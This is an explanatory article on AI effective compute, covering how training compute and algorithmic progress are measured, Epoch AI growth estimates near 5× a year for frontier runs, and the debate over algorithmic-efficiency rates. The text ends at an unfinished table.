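# Compute scaling rates and the hardware investment behind tenfold annual growth in effective compute

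## What effective compute is and how a tenfold rate is made up

Effective compute measures the resources that go into training an artificial intelligence model. It combines the amount of calculation a developer's chips perform with the quality of the algorithms that use it. A developer can raise it by buying more or better chips, running them for longer, or finding methods that reach the same result with less calculation. Forecasters use the measure because it puts hardware and software on one scale. By common estimates, it has grown about tenfold a year or somewhat faster. Hardware purchases account for only some of the factors that multiply to produce tenfold growth, so what a developer must buy each year to sustain that rate depends on the size of each factor.

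### Units and definitions

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. Training compute is the number of FLOP a developer uses to train one model. For language models, a standard approximation is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest training run listed by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, was for xAI's Grok 4 and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

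A chip's speed is a different quantity, measured in FLOP per second, and it depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers and about half that with 16-bit ones. Because companies own many kinds of chip, analysts often convert a whole fleet into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak 8-bit rate by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak 8-bit rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Real workloads fall well short of these specified peak rates.

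Algorithmic progress is the yearly factor by which the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls. If a result that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP last year takes 3 × 10²⁴ this year, algorithmic progress is 3×. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by all the algorithmic progress since a base year. If the base year is 2024 and algorithmic progress is 3× per year, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 amounts to 9 × 10²⁶ effective FLOP, which is what a developer using only 2024 methods would have needed for the same result. Choosing a different base year changes the level of effective compute but not its growth rate.

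Hernandez and Brown (2020) gave an early version of the idea in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They imagined scaling up the models of 2012, with more compute, parameters and data and a little tuning "but nothing more clever than that", until they matched the models of 2018. Between those years, the physical compute of the largest experiments grew about 300,000-fold and image-recognition algorithms became 25 times as efficient. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. That averages about 14× a year over six years, with roughly 8× from physical compute and 1.7× from algorithms. Hernandez and Brown considered this the most speculative part of their paper and thought 25× was probably too low.

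All of this also depends on how one measures "a fixed capability". *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used the error models make in predicting text, which is easy to compare across a decade. But *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) points out that prediction error is an imperfect guide to how well a model does useful work.

### Growth factors, doubling times and orders of magnitude

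Writers express the same growth as a yearly factor, a doubling time, or a number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten, or OOMs) per year. If a quantity grows by a factor of g each year, its doubling time in months is 12 × log 2 ÷ log g, and it grows by log₁₀ g orders of magnitude per year. The rates below for chips and training runs come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026.

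| Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49× | 1.7 years | 0.17 | AI chip performance per dollar since 2023 |
| 2.5× | 9 months | 0.40 | Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 0.48 | A common figure for algorithmic progress |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 | Training compute of frontier language models since 2020 |
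| 10× | 3.6 months | 1.00 | The round figure for effective compute |
| 15× | 3.1 months | 1.18 | 5× physical growth with 3× from algorithms |

When two trends multiply, their growth factors multiply and their orders of magnitude add. The reciprocals of their doubling times also add, so if one trend doubles every 5.2 months and the other every 7.6, their product doubles every 1 ÷ (1/5.2 + 1/7.6) months, or about 3.1.

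Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, cited Epoch's estimates in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel soon after GPT-4's release. Epoch estimated at the time that training budgets were doubling about every six months, hardware efficiency about every two years and algorithmic efficiency in less than a year. That makes two doublings a year from budgets, half a doubling from hardware and at least one from algorithms. Three and a half doublings a year multiply effective compute by about 11.

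### The growth identity

Shulman's three sources need one addition, which is time. Suppose a developer has spent a certain sum on chips. That sum, multiplied by price-performance (the computing power that a dollar of chips buys, after inflation), gives the speed of the fleet. A training run then uses some share of the fleet for some number of seconds, and the product is the run's training compute. Multiplying again by accumulated algorithmic progress gives effective compute. Every quantity enters as a factor, so the yearly growth rates multiply as well:

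**growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance × growth from longer runs or a larger share of compute given to training × algorithmic progress**

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool, has almost the same structure. It calculates "physical FLOP" from investment and price-performance, then adjusts for algorithms to get "effective FLOP". A complete identity would also include utilization, the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. Epoch AI found that utilization grew by only about 1.1× a year, based on data from just 22 models, so omitting it makes little difference.

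Unlike the others, the third factor has a ceiling. Frontier training runs have lengthened by about 1.4× a year since 2020, but a developer who starts a very long run commits to chips and methods that will be out of date before it ends. Epoch AI estimated that runs stop being worth lengthening at about nine months, and expected the trend to reach that point around 2027. The share of compute that goes to the final run has more room to rise. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts it at about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. Raising that share to 20% would give a one-time doubling in the size of a run.

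In the identity above, "spending" means the purchase of chips, which a developer can then run for one month or for nine. Denain and Wu instead price a training run by the chip-hour, as if the developer rented every chip, so a run that lasts twice as long costs twice as much. Their spending figure already includes the length of the run, and multiplying by it again would count it twice. On Epoch's dashboard, the cost of training runs rises by 3.5× a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49× from price-performance gives 5.2×, which is about the growth rate of training compute and leaves no further growth to attribute to longer runs.

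For frontier models since 2018, Epoch found that the number of chips per run grew by 1.69× a year, the length of runs by 1.53× and the speed of each chip by 1.41×. Dividing the logarithm of each rate by the sum of the three logarithms gives each factor's share of the combined growth, which is about 41% for the number of chips, 33% for run length and 27% for chip speed.

### Why the factors multiply, and where that breaks down

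The informal reason for multiplying is that developers have more compute and can also do more with each unit of it. Ho and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its parameters N and its training data D. They then replaced N and D with "effective" versions that grow exponentially with the calendar:

N_eff = N × e^(at) and D_eff = D × e^(bt)

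Here t is the number of years since the base year, and a and b are rates estimated from the data. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, effective compute is 6 × N_eff × D_eff, which equals physical compute times e^((a+b)t). This algorithmic multiplier depends only on the date, so it is the same for small and large runs.

That last property is an assumption, and there is evidence against it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared LSTMs, an older type of language model, with the modern transformer design. According to Epoch AI's account, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. By the paper's extrapolation, the move to transformers and a later change in the balance between model size and data account for 88% of the measured efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale. Both changes improve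 efficiency more at larger scale. The experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the extrapolation runs to 10²³, so the exact share deserves little trust, but the dependence on scale matters for anyone using the identity. The identity can still break down a past year's growth, but it is less reliable for estimating what would happen if spending stopped growing, because some of the measured algorithmic progress might stop too.

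*GATE* (2025), a paper that presents an economic model of AI automation, mentions two other things that a single number for effective compute leaves out. First, some steps in training must happen one after another, so many chips working in parallel cannot fully replace faster ones. Second, algorithms may improve faster at reproducing what AI can already do than at extending it. The paper still uses the concept as a simplification, which seems reasonable.

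### Fifteenfold, tenfold and the range around them

Current central estimates put physical compute growth at 5× a year and algorithmic progress at 3×, so effective compute grows 15× a year. For tenfold growth, if algorithms still supply 3×, physical compute has to grow by about 3.3×. Better chips provide a factor of 1.49 at constant spending, which leaves about 2.2×. If training runs keep lengthening by 1.4× a year, spending on chips has to rise by about 1.6× a year. Once they stop lengthening, it has to rise by the full 2.2×. Tenfold growth therefore requires spending on chips to roughly double each year while algorithms keep improving.

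"Tenfold" is a round number within a wide range. Epoch's interval for annual growth in physical compute is 4× to 6×, and one of its intervals for algorithmic progress is 2× to 6×. Multiplying the low ends gives 8× a year and multiplying the high ends gives 36×, though neither combination is very likely. Over three years, 8× a year compounds to about 500-fold growth, 10× to 1,000-fold and 15× to nearly 3,400-fold.

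Some writers also use "10× a year" for software progress alone rather than for effective compute as a whole, which can cause confusion. In the newsletter post that describes the transformer experiments, the author's best guess for software progress, including better data and the later stages of training, is about 10× a year, with a range from 2× to 50×. Combined with 5× growth in physical compute, that would mean effective compute growing 50× a year.

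### The compute of a run, a company and the world

Figures for compute growth also differ because they measure different things. The 5× rate covers only the final training runs of the largest models, not experiments, failed attempts or serving users. A developer can use less compute for a final run even as it expands. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5...*, although the company's compute spending on research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

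A company's compute is everything it can use for research, training and serving customers, and it may rent most of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, which is growth of roughly 4× a year. The amount of compute a company owns is a poor guide to how much its AI laboratory uses. Google owned about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but its laboratory, Google DeepMind, used perhaps 1.6 million, because Google rents out much of the rest or needs it for other products.

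Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and perhaps 16 million of those were installed and running. The world's stock roughly tripled during that year.

*My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a frontier run in 2026 takes about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is what 200,000 H100s would perform in three months at 40% of their peak speed. Such a run would have occupied about a ninth of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, and a little over 1% of the AI chips then running in the world.

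With 3× from algorithms, effective compute would have grown about 15× a year for the largest run, 12× for OpenAI and 9× for the world's stock. These rates can differ only for a time, because a run can grow faster than its developer's fleet only until it takes up the whole fleet, and a developer can grow faster than the world only until it uses most of the world's chips. In Epoch's illustration, two companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five, after which they can grow little faster than the supply of chips.

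## How fast the compute of training runs has grown

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown 5× a year, based on its database of more than 3,500 AI models. Developers rarely publish the compute of their largest runs, so Epoch estimates it for each model. It then selects the models that were the largest of their time and fits a growth rate to them. The long-run rate changes little under different choices at each step, but evidence for the period since early 2025 is limited.

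### Estimating the compute of one run

If a model's size and training data are known, the simplest way to estimate its training compute is to count operations. The forward pass, in which the model processes a token and makes a prediction, takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many. Training therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. In many recent models, each token passes through only some of the parameters, and N counts only these active parameters. This makes a headline total such as "six trillion parameters" a poor guide to training compute.

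Some developers describe their hardware instead. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the database's documentation, explains how to calculate compute in these cases by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the utilization, which is typically 30–50% in large runs. OpenAI wrote that one version of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. A V100 has a peak speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and a day has 86,400 seconds, so at an assumed utilization of 30% the run used about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

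The estimate for GPT-4 relies on similar secondhand reports. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so at full speed those chips would have performed about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ implies a utilization of about 30%, which is plausible.

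When a developer reveals neither, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score using models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that matches the new model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. Epoch tested the method by leaving out known models one at a time, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

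| Model | Release | Estimated FLOP | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Reported chips and duration |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Hardware details and benchmark scores |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Parameters and data |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Hardware, duration and company statements |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
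| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Comparison with earlier Anthropic models |

The figure for GPT-4.5 is probably too low. In a later article, Epoch AI used about $200 million as an illustrative cost for the model's main training phase and estimated that Grok 4's training cost about $500 million. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, $200 million would buy 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the figure in the table. Errors of that size are normal, since Epoch expects the records it labels "confident" to be right within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of about 30.

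### From single runs to a growth rate

Epoch calls a model a frontier model if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The compute needed to qualify rises over time, so a run that qualified in 2020 would not qualify today. To find the growth rate, Epoch plots the logarithm of each model's compute against its release date and fits a straight line. To estimate the uncertainty, it repeatedly draws random samples from the same set of models, refits the line to each sample, and reports the range containing 90% of the slopes.

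In 2024, Epoch AI applied this to several groups of models and recommended a summary figure of 4–5× a year. "Notable" models in the table below are those that advanced the state of the art, drew many citations, were widely used or were historically important.

| Group of models | Period | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
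| Frontier models, recent years | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |

The 9.5× rate for language models is an outlier because it includes several years of catching up with the largest AI systems of other kinds. Language models started out small and drew level around 2020, roughly when GPT-3 appeared. After that, their training compute grew about as fast as that of the frontier as a whole.

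Training compute at the frontier has grown by about 5.1× to 5.5× a year since 2010, whether the frontier is defined as the top five models or the top twenty. Outliers affect the estimates more than this definition does. Epoch left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing programs from DeepMind that used extraordinary amounts of compute for 2017, and including them lowers growth since 2018 from 4.2× to 3.3× a year. The frontier seems to have slowed around 2018 either way. Epoch suggests, though not confidently, that early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale up quickly until runs reached about 10²² FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters.

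Epoch checked its estimate of 4–5× annual growth by extrapolating from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. Growth of 4× a year gives 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the release of GPT-4, and 5× gives 3 × 10²⁵. GPT-4's estimated compute, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, falls between them, and Gemini Ultra also fits the trend. This test is weaker than it looks, because both models are in the data used to estimate the 4–5× rate. Using only models released before GPT-3, Epoch found annual growth of 3.2× for notable models and 6.9× for frontier models. At those rates, compute would have grown roughly 60-fold or 900-fold from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra, while the actual increase was about 170-fold.

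Epoch AI currently estimates that the training compute of the five largest language models at any time has grown 5× a year since 2020, with an interval of 4× to 6×. The closest equivalent in the 2024 analysis was 5.0× a year for the ten largest language models. The headline figure therefore changed from "4–5×" to "5×" mostly because it covers different models and a different period, so the change is not evidence that growth has sped up.

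### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

The breakdown given earlier (1.69× a year from more chips, 1.53× from longer runs and 1.41× from faster chips) covers the years since 2018. The three rates multiply to only about 3.6× a year, while training compute grew by 4.2× a year over the same period. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data, since it knows the chip count for some models and the duration for others. Among models for which it has data on all three factors, their product grew by 4.3× a year.

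If the same proportions applied to growth of 5×, developers would be using 1.9 times as many chips each year, for 1.7 times as long, with each chip 1.5 times as fast. But Epoch AI found that training time has grown 1.4× a year since 2020 (interval 1.3× to 1.5×), which suggests that longer runs contributed less. Epoch based that rate on 38 language models that were among the five largest when they came out and whose training time it could estimate.

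Epoch says that longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. However, if run length grew by 1.4× a year and compute by 5×, longer runs account for only about a fifth of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If chips also became 1.41× faster each year, the number of chips per run must have grown by about 2.5× a year. The number of chips also accounts for a larger share of growth in Epoch's breakdown when only the five largest models are included, at 48% instead of about 40%.

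The limit of about nine months on useful run length follows from a short calculation. Suppose that a run has to end on a fixed date, so a longer one must start earlier, with older technology. If technology improves at a continuous rate k per year, a run of L years delivers effective compute in proportion to

L × e^(−kL)

This is largest when L = 1/k. In its central case, Epoch assumes that each year algorithms improve by 3× and the computing power a dollar buys grows by 1.35×, so k = ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Faster progress would shorten it, to under six months if algorithms improved by 6× a year.

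On the 1.4× trend, frontier runs would reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027. The interval spans August 2025 to September 2029, so some developers may have reached the limit already. The calculation assumes smooth progress and leaves out growth in training budgets, which would favor even shorter runs. Epoch expects this effect to be small because developers can add newly bought chips partway through a run.

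Once training runs stop getting longer, compute growth would fall from 5× a year to about 3.6×, or to 2.9× if longer runs account for a third of the growth. Developers could make up the difference only by adding chips faster, either in one cluster or by spreading a run across several.

### The largest runs since early 2025

Most of the evidence for these rates comes from a time when developers disclosed more. Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes the annual AI Index, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. It also reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades companies on disclosure, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

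The effect was already visible in mid-2025, when Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had used at least 10²⁵ FLOP. It labeled nine of the estimates as high-precision, none of them for models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It gave no figure for eight other models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Benchmark scores could not provide reliable compute estimates for "reasoning" models such as these, which do extra computation before answering and so score higher than their training compute alone would suggest.

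Missing data of this kind distorts the recent trend more than the long-run average. If the estimates at the end of a six-year series were all three times too high, measured growth of 5× a year would mean true growth of about 4.2×, which is still inside Epoch's interval. If the same 5× a year were measured over only the last 18 months, the same error would mean true growth of 2.4× a year.

Some evidence also suggests that the largest runs grew slowly for a while. Grok 3 used an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4, released five months later, used about 5 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most of the best models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. The 5× trend follows the largest models, which were not always the most capable.

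Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. To continue the pattern of earlier GPT models, GPT-5 would have needed a training run of about 10²⁷ FLOP, which would probably have used half of those GPUs for three months. OpenAI also needed the chips for experiments and serving users. Josh You expected no new run of that size before 2027, counting only the main training phase.

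It may have come sooner. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a newsletter post on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, cites a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the model used around 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the figure for Grok 4. Greenblatt inferred this from Anthropic's total supply of compute, not from details of the run. The post reports finding no reliable estimates for other recent models. Epoch AI still names Grok 4 as the largest known run on a summary page that includes data from July 2026, though some of the page's other figures are out of date.

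If the guess is right, the largest run grew by about 4.0× a year between GPT-3 in May 2020 and Mythos Preview in April 2026. The rate from GPT-3 to Grok 4 is 4.3× a year. Both rates are near the low end of Epoch's interval, but GPT-3 was unusually large for its date, so any comparison that starts there gives a low rate. Growth of 5× a year from GPT-3 would have led to a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by April 2026, and there is no public evidence of one.

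Estimates based on a company's capacity also depend heavily on assumptions about the run. The earlier figure of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a 2026 run assumes three months of 8-bit arithmetic. With 16-bit numbers, it would be half as large. Epoch does not adjust its totals for precision, so a switch to 8-bit training appears in its series as a doubling of compute, even if the developer has bought no new chips. If the 1.4× trend in run length continues to the end of 2026, however, a typical frontier run would last about seven and a half months and use 2.5 times as much compute as a three-month run.

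Grok 5 may set the next record. In April 2026 Elon Musk said that the Colossus 2 data center in Memphis was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Grok 5 was due in the first quarter of 2026 but had not come out by December 7. Epoch AI estimates the data center's capacity at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Running all of it for three months at 40% of peak speed would yield about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly twenty times Grok 4's total. An actual run would use far less, because the seven models share the data center and Anthropic has contracted for some of its capacity.

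### What counts as training

Until late 2024, almost all of a language model's training compute went to pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. Post-training, which refines the model afterwards, took perhaps 1%. Then developers began to use reinforcement learning on a large scale to improve reasoning. The model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. According to an article by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team, the compute for this kind of training grew tenfold every three to five months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute and grew tenfold every four months, it would equal pre-training compute in eight months. That pace could not last, because reinforcement learning soon becomes a large part of the total budget.

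Epoch's rules for counting training compute are not entirely clear. In the article with Google DeepMind's team, Epoch says it adds pre-training and post-training compute together without weighting them. But its documentation says that compute for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) goes in a separate column, and that the distinction depends partly on how developers describe their work. Epoch could therefore count two similar runs differently. This matters little in practice for closed models, since outsiders rarely know how much compute went to either phase.

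Epoch left out the two AlphaGo programs partly because most of their training compute went into simulating games to generate data. Reinforcement learning for language models also uses compute to generate attempts that the model learns from. If that compute counts toward a language model's total in 2026, the case for excluding the AlphaGo programs is weaker than it was in 2024, and including them lowers the growth rate since 2018.

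The total also excludes other uses of compute. Epoch does not count the generation of synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, this was about 25% of the pre-training budget. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", and the usual count excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models this way. Reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, also use compute that the total omits. All three practices have become more common, so a series that leaves them out increasingly understates the compute needed to produce a frontier model.

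Counting reinforcement learning, by contrast, raises the measured growth rate. If reinforcement learning rises from almost nothing to half of all training compute over two years, the annual growth factor for total compute is 1.4 times that for pre-training compute. Total growth of 5× a year would then correspond to pre-training growth of only about 3.5× a year.

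## How much better algorithms add

Effective compute also grows when developers find ways to get the same result from fewer operations. Researchers infer this algorithmic progress from how capable past models were, how much compute went into them and when they came out. The most widely used figure, about 3× a year, describes language models from 2012 to 2023. Later estimates range from 1.6× to about 60× a year, largely because they measure different things.

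### Fitting performance to compute and date

The usual method relates a model's capability C to its training compute F with an equation such as

C = k × ln F + b

The slope k is the capability a developer gains by multiplying compute by e (about 2.7), and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The estimate depends on separating k from b accurately, which is difficult because developers bought more chips and adopted better methods in the same years.

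Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the gain from better algorithms in 2024 using data from hundreds of language models, with capability measured by prediction error. They found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months. That is a gain of 2.8× a year, which most writers round to 3×, and about 22,000-fold over the whole period studied. Using updated data, Epoch AI gives a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64× for the annual gain.

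The study assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms on any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill objected that some laboratories have better methods than others, and that progress might be as much as nine times slower after accounting for this. In 2025, Whitfill and two colleagues nevertheless estimated progress at 3× a year, with an interval of 2× to 40×.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

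Models soon reach the top scores on most benchmarks, so no single benchmark covers a long period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. It treated each score as an S-shaped function of the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, so the scale can rank two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

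They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained the models in each family with the same methods at several sizes, so differences within a family should reflect compute alone. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. That gives e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year.

The result is fragile because it is sensitive to k, which is in the denominator of an exponent. Each family has only four models, and k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. With the same rise in b, a k of 0.12 gives 12× a year and a k of 0.20 gives 4.4×. When Ho and colleagues (2025) also fitted b separately for each family, the central estimates ranged from 4× to 20×, and the intervals from 1× to 50×.

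Experiments avoid the problem of separating compute from date, but at a much smaller scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published model design and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained new models with combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed by 12× and better model designs by 3.7×. Combining the newest data and design gave a gain of 1.57× a year. Patel and Han expected a figure below 3× because their runs were small and left out synthetic data, text written by human experts and improvements in how models split text into tokens.

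The large share from data supports Beren Millidge's argument in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that the usual name for these gains is misleading. Continued growth in effective compute depends partly on whether developers can keep finding better data. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested were selected from the same web crawl, and selecting from it more carefully can yield only limited gains.

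Nanochat, a small open-source model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, provides a cruder check. It matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a skeptical forum post from February 2026, attributes about 6× of this 600-fold fall to cheaper hardware. The remaining 100× works out to 1.9× a year. That split is a rough guess, but even if hardware prices had not fallen, the rate would be only 2.5×.

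People inside AI companies tend to give higher figures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4× a year in 2025, whereas a 2020 paper from his team suggested 1.68×. The forum post argues that the newer figure probably counts some gains twice. Suppose a developer adds chips to a training run, and utilization falls from 60% to 40% because the chips spend longer waiting for one another. If engineers then restore it to 60%, the company might record a 1.5× improvement in its methods. Outsiders who estimate training compute from the number of chips and normal utilization have already included that improvement, so multiplying by it again would count it twice.

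Eli Lifland's *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* also estimates a higher rate, 6.3× a year. Most measures at a fixed level of performance gave 2.5× to 3.5×, and Lifland's overall estimate is higher partly because these measures leave out gains from post-training.

### Catching up with a known result

The term "algorithmic progress" is used for two different rates. The catch-up rate is how fast the compute needed to reproduce an existing result falls. The frontier rate is how fast better methods improve the best models at a given amount of compute. The catch-up rate determines how soon smaller developers can match today's leaders, while a forecast of the leaders' own effective compute depends on the frontier rate.

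The highest recent estimate is for catch-up progress. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute combined Epoch's compute estimates with an index of ten benchmarks. For thresholds at every five points on the index, Scher identified the models that had reached each threshold with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The median slope was 16× a year. An average of nine slopes, weighted by Scher's judgment, was 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or 57×, rounded to 60× in the title.

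The 45-point threshold raises that average considerably. Its slope was nearly 30,000× a year, and without it the weighted average falls to about 25×. The line for this threshold starts with Grok 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the threshold about a week later with much less compute, a difference that did not come from a week of algorithmic progress. Grok 3 only partly explains the steep slope, however, since the slope without it is still more than 3,000× a year. Scher expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

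Catch-up is probably still faster than 3× a year. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed its Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to 40× a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers and cost more to run on the same tests, which offsets some of the saving in training.

It would be a mistake to multiply 60× by the 5× growth in frontier training compute and conclude that effective compute grows 300× a year, mainly because imitating a model with little compute requires an original that took much more. Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, is the clearest case. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT, the model it imitated, with 3% of the training compute. That is a 33-fold saving if one counts only DistilBERT's own training, but it would not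 have helped anyone build a model better than BERT, because a developer at the frontier has no better model to learn from.

The benchmark record also contradicts a 300× rate. On the scale that Ho and colleagues (2025) built, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year. With k at 0.168, that means effective compute grew about 26× a year (e^(0.55/0.168)). Growth of 300× would have produced an improvement of 0.96 units a year. This check relies on the same uncertain k as before, but 300× would fit only if k were 0.096, which is lower than in any of the three Llama families.

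*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model to reach a given benchmark score fell 5× to 10× a year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, it attributes about 3× a year to better algorithms. Much of that gain may come from distilling large models into small ones, so its agreement with the 3× for training is largely a coincidence.

### Gains that depend on scale

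The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the run, so measured progress depends on how much compute a developer has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates by extrapolation that the methods it covers gave a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 for a run of about 10²² FLOP, or 2.1× a year. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same methods gave only about a 20-fold gain. A university group with a few chips therefore saw a small fraction of the progress that a large company saw.

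This makes it harder to separate hardware gains from algorithmic gains. If a developer switches to transformers once and then changes only the size of its runs, each new model has a larger efficiency advantage over an LSTM of the same size, so measured algorithmic progress continues, but there is none when the baseline is an earlier transformer. In the paper's example, a series of modern transformers improves by 63% a year against LSTMs and by 0% against ordinary transformers.

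The example assumes that compute grows 4.1× a year, so a yearly gain of 1.63× means that the advantage over LSTMs rises with compute to the power of about 0.35. Scale alone would then add 5^0.35, or about 1.7× a year, of apparent algorithmic progress if physical compute grew 5× a year, but only 1.15× if it grew 1.5× a year. Part of the historical 3× would therefore disappear if developers stopped enlarging their training runs, even if researchers kept inventing at the same pace.

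In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested the distinction between compute-dependent innovations, which help mainly in large runs, and compute-independent ones, which help at any size. They used nanoGPT, a small program for training models like GPT-2, to train models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. They calculated each gain as the number of steps the baseline took divided by the number the modified model needed to reach the same error. A value below 1 means the method wasted compute.

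| Method | Expected type | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
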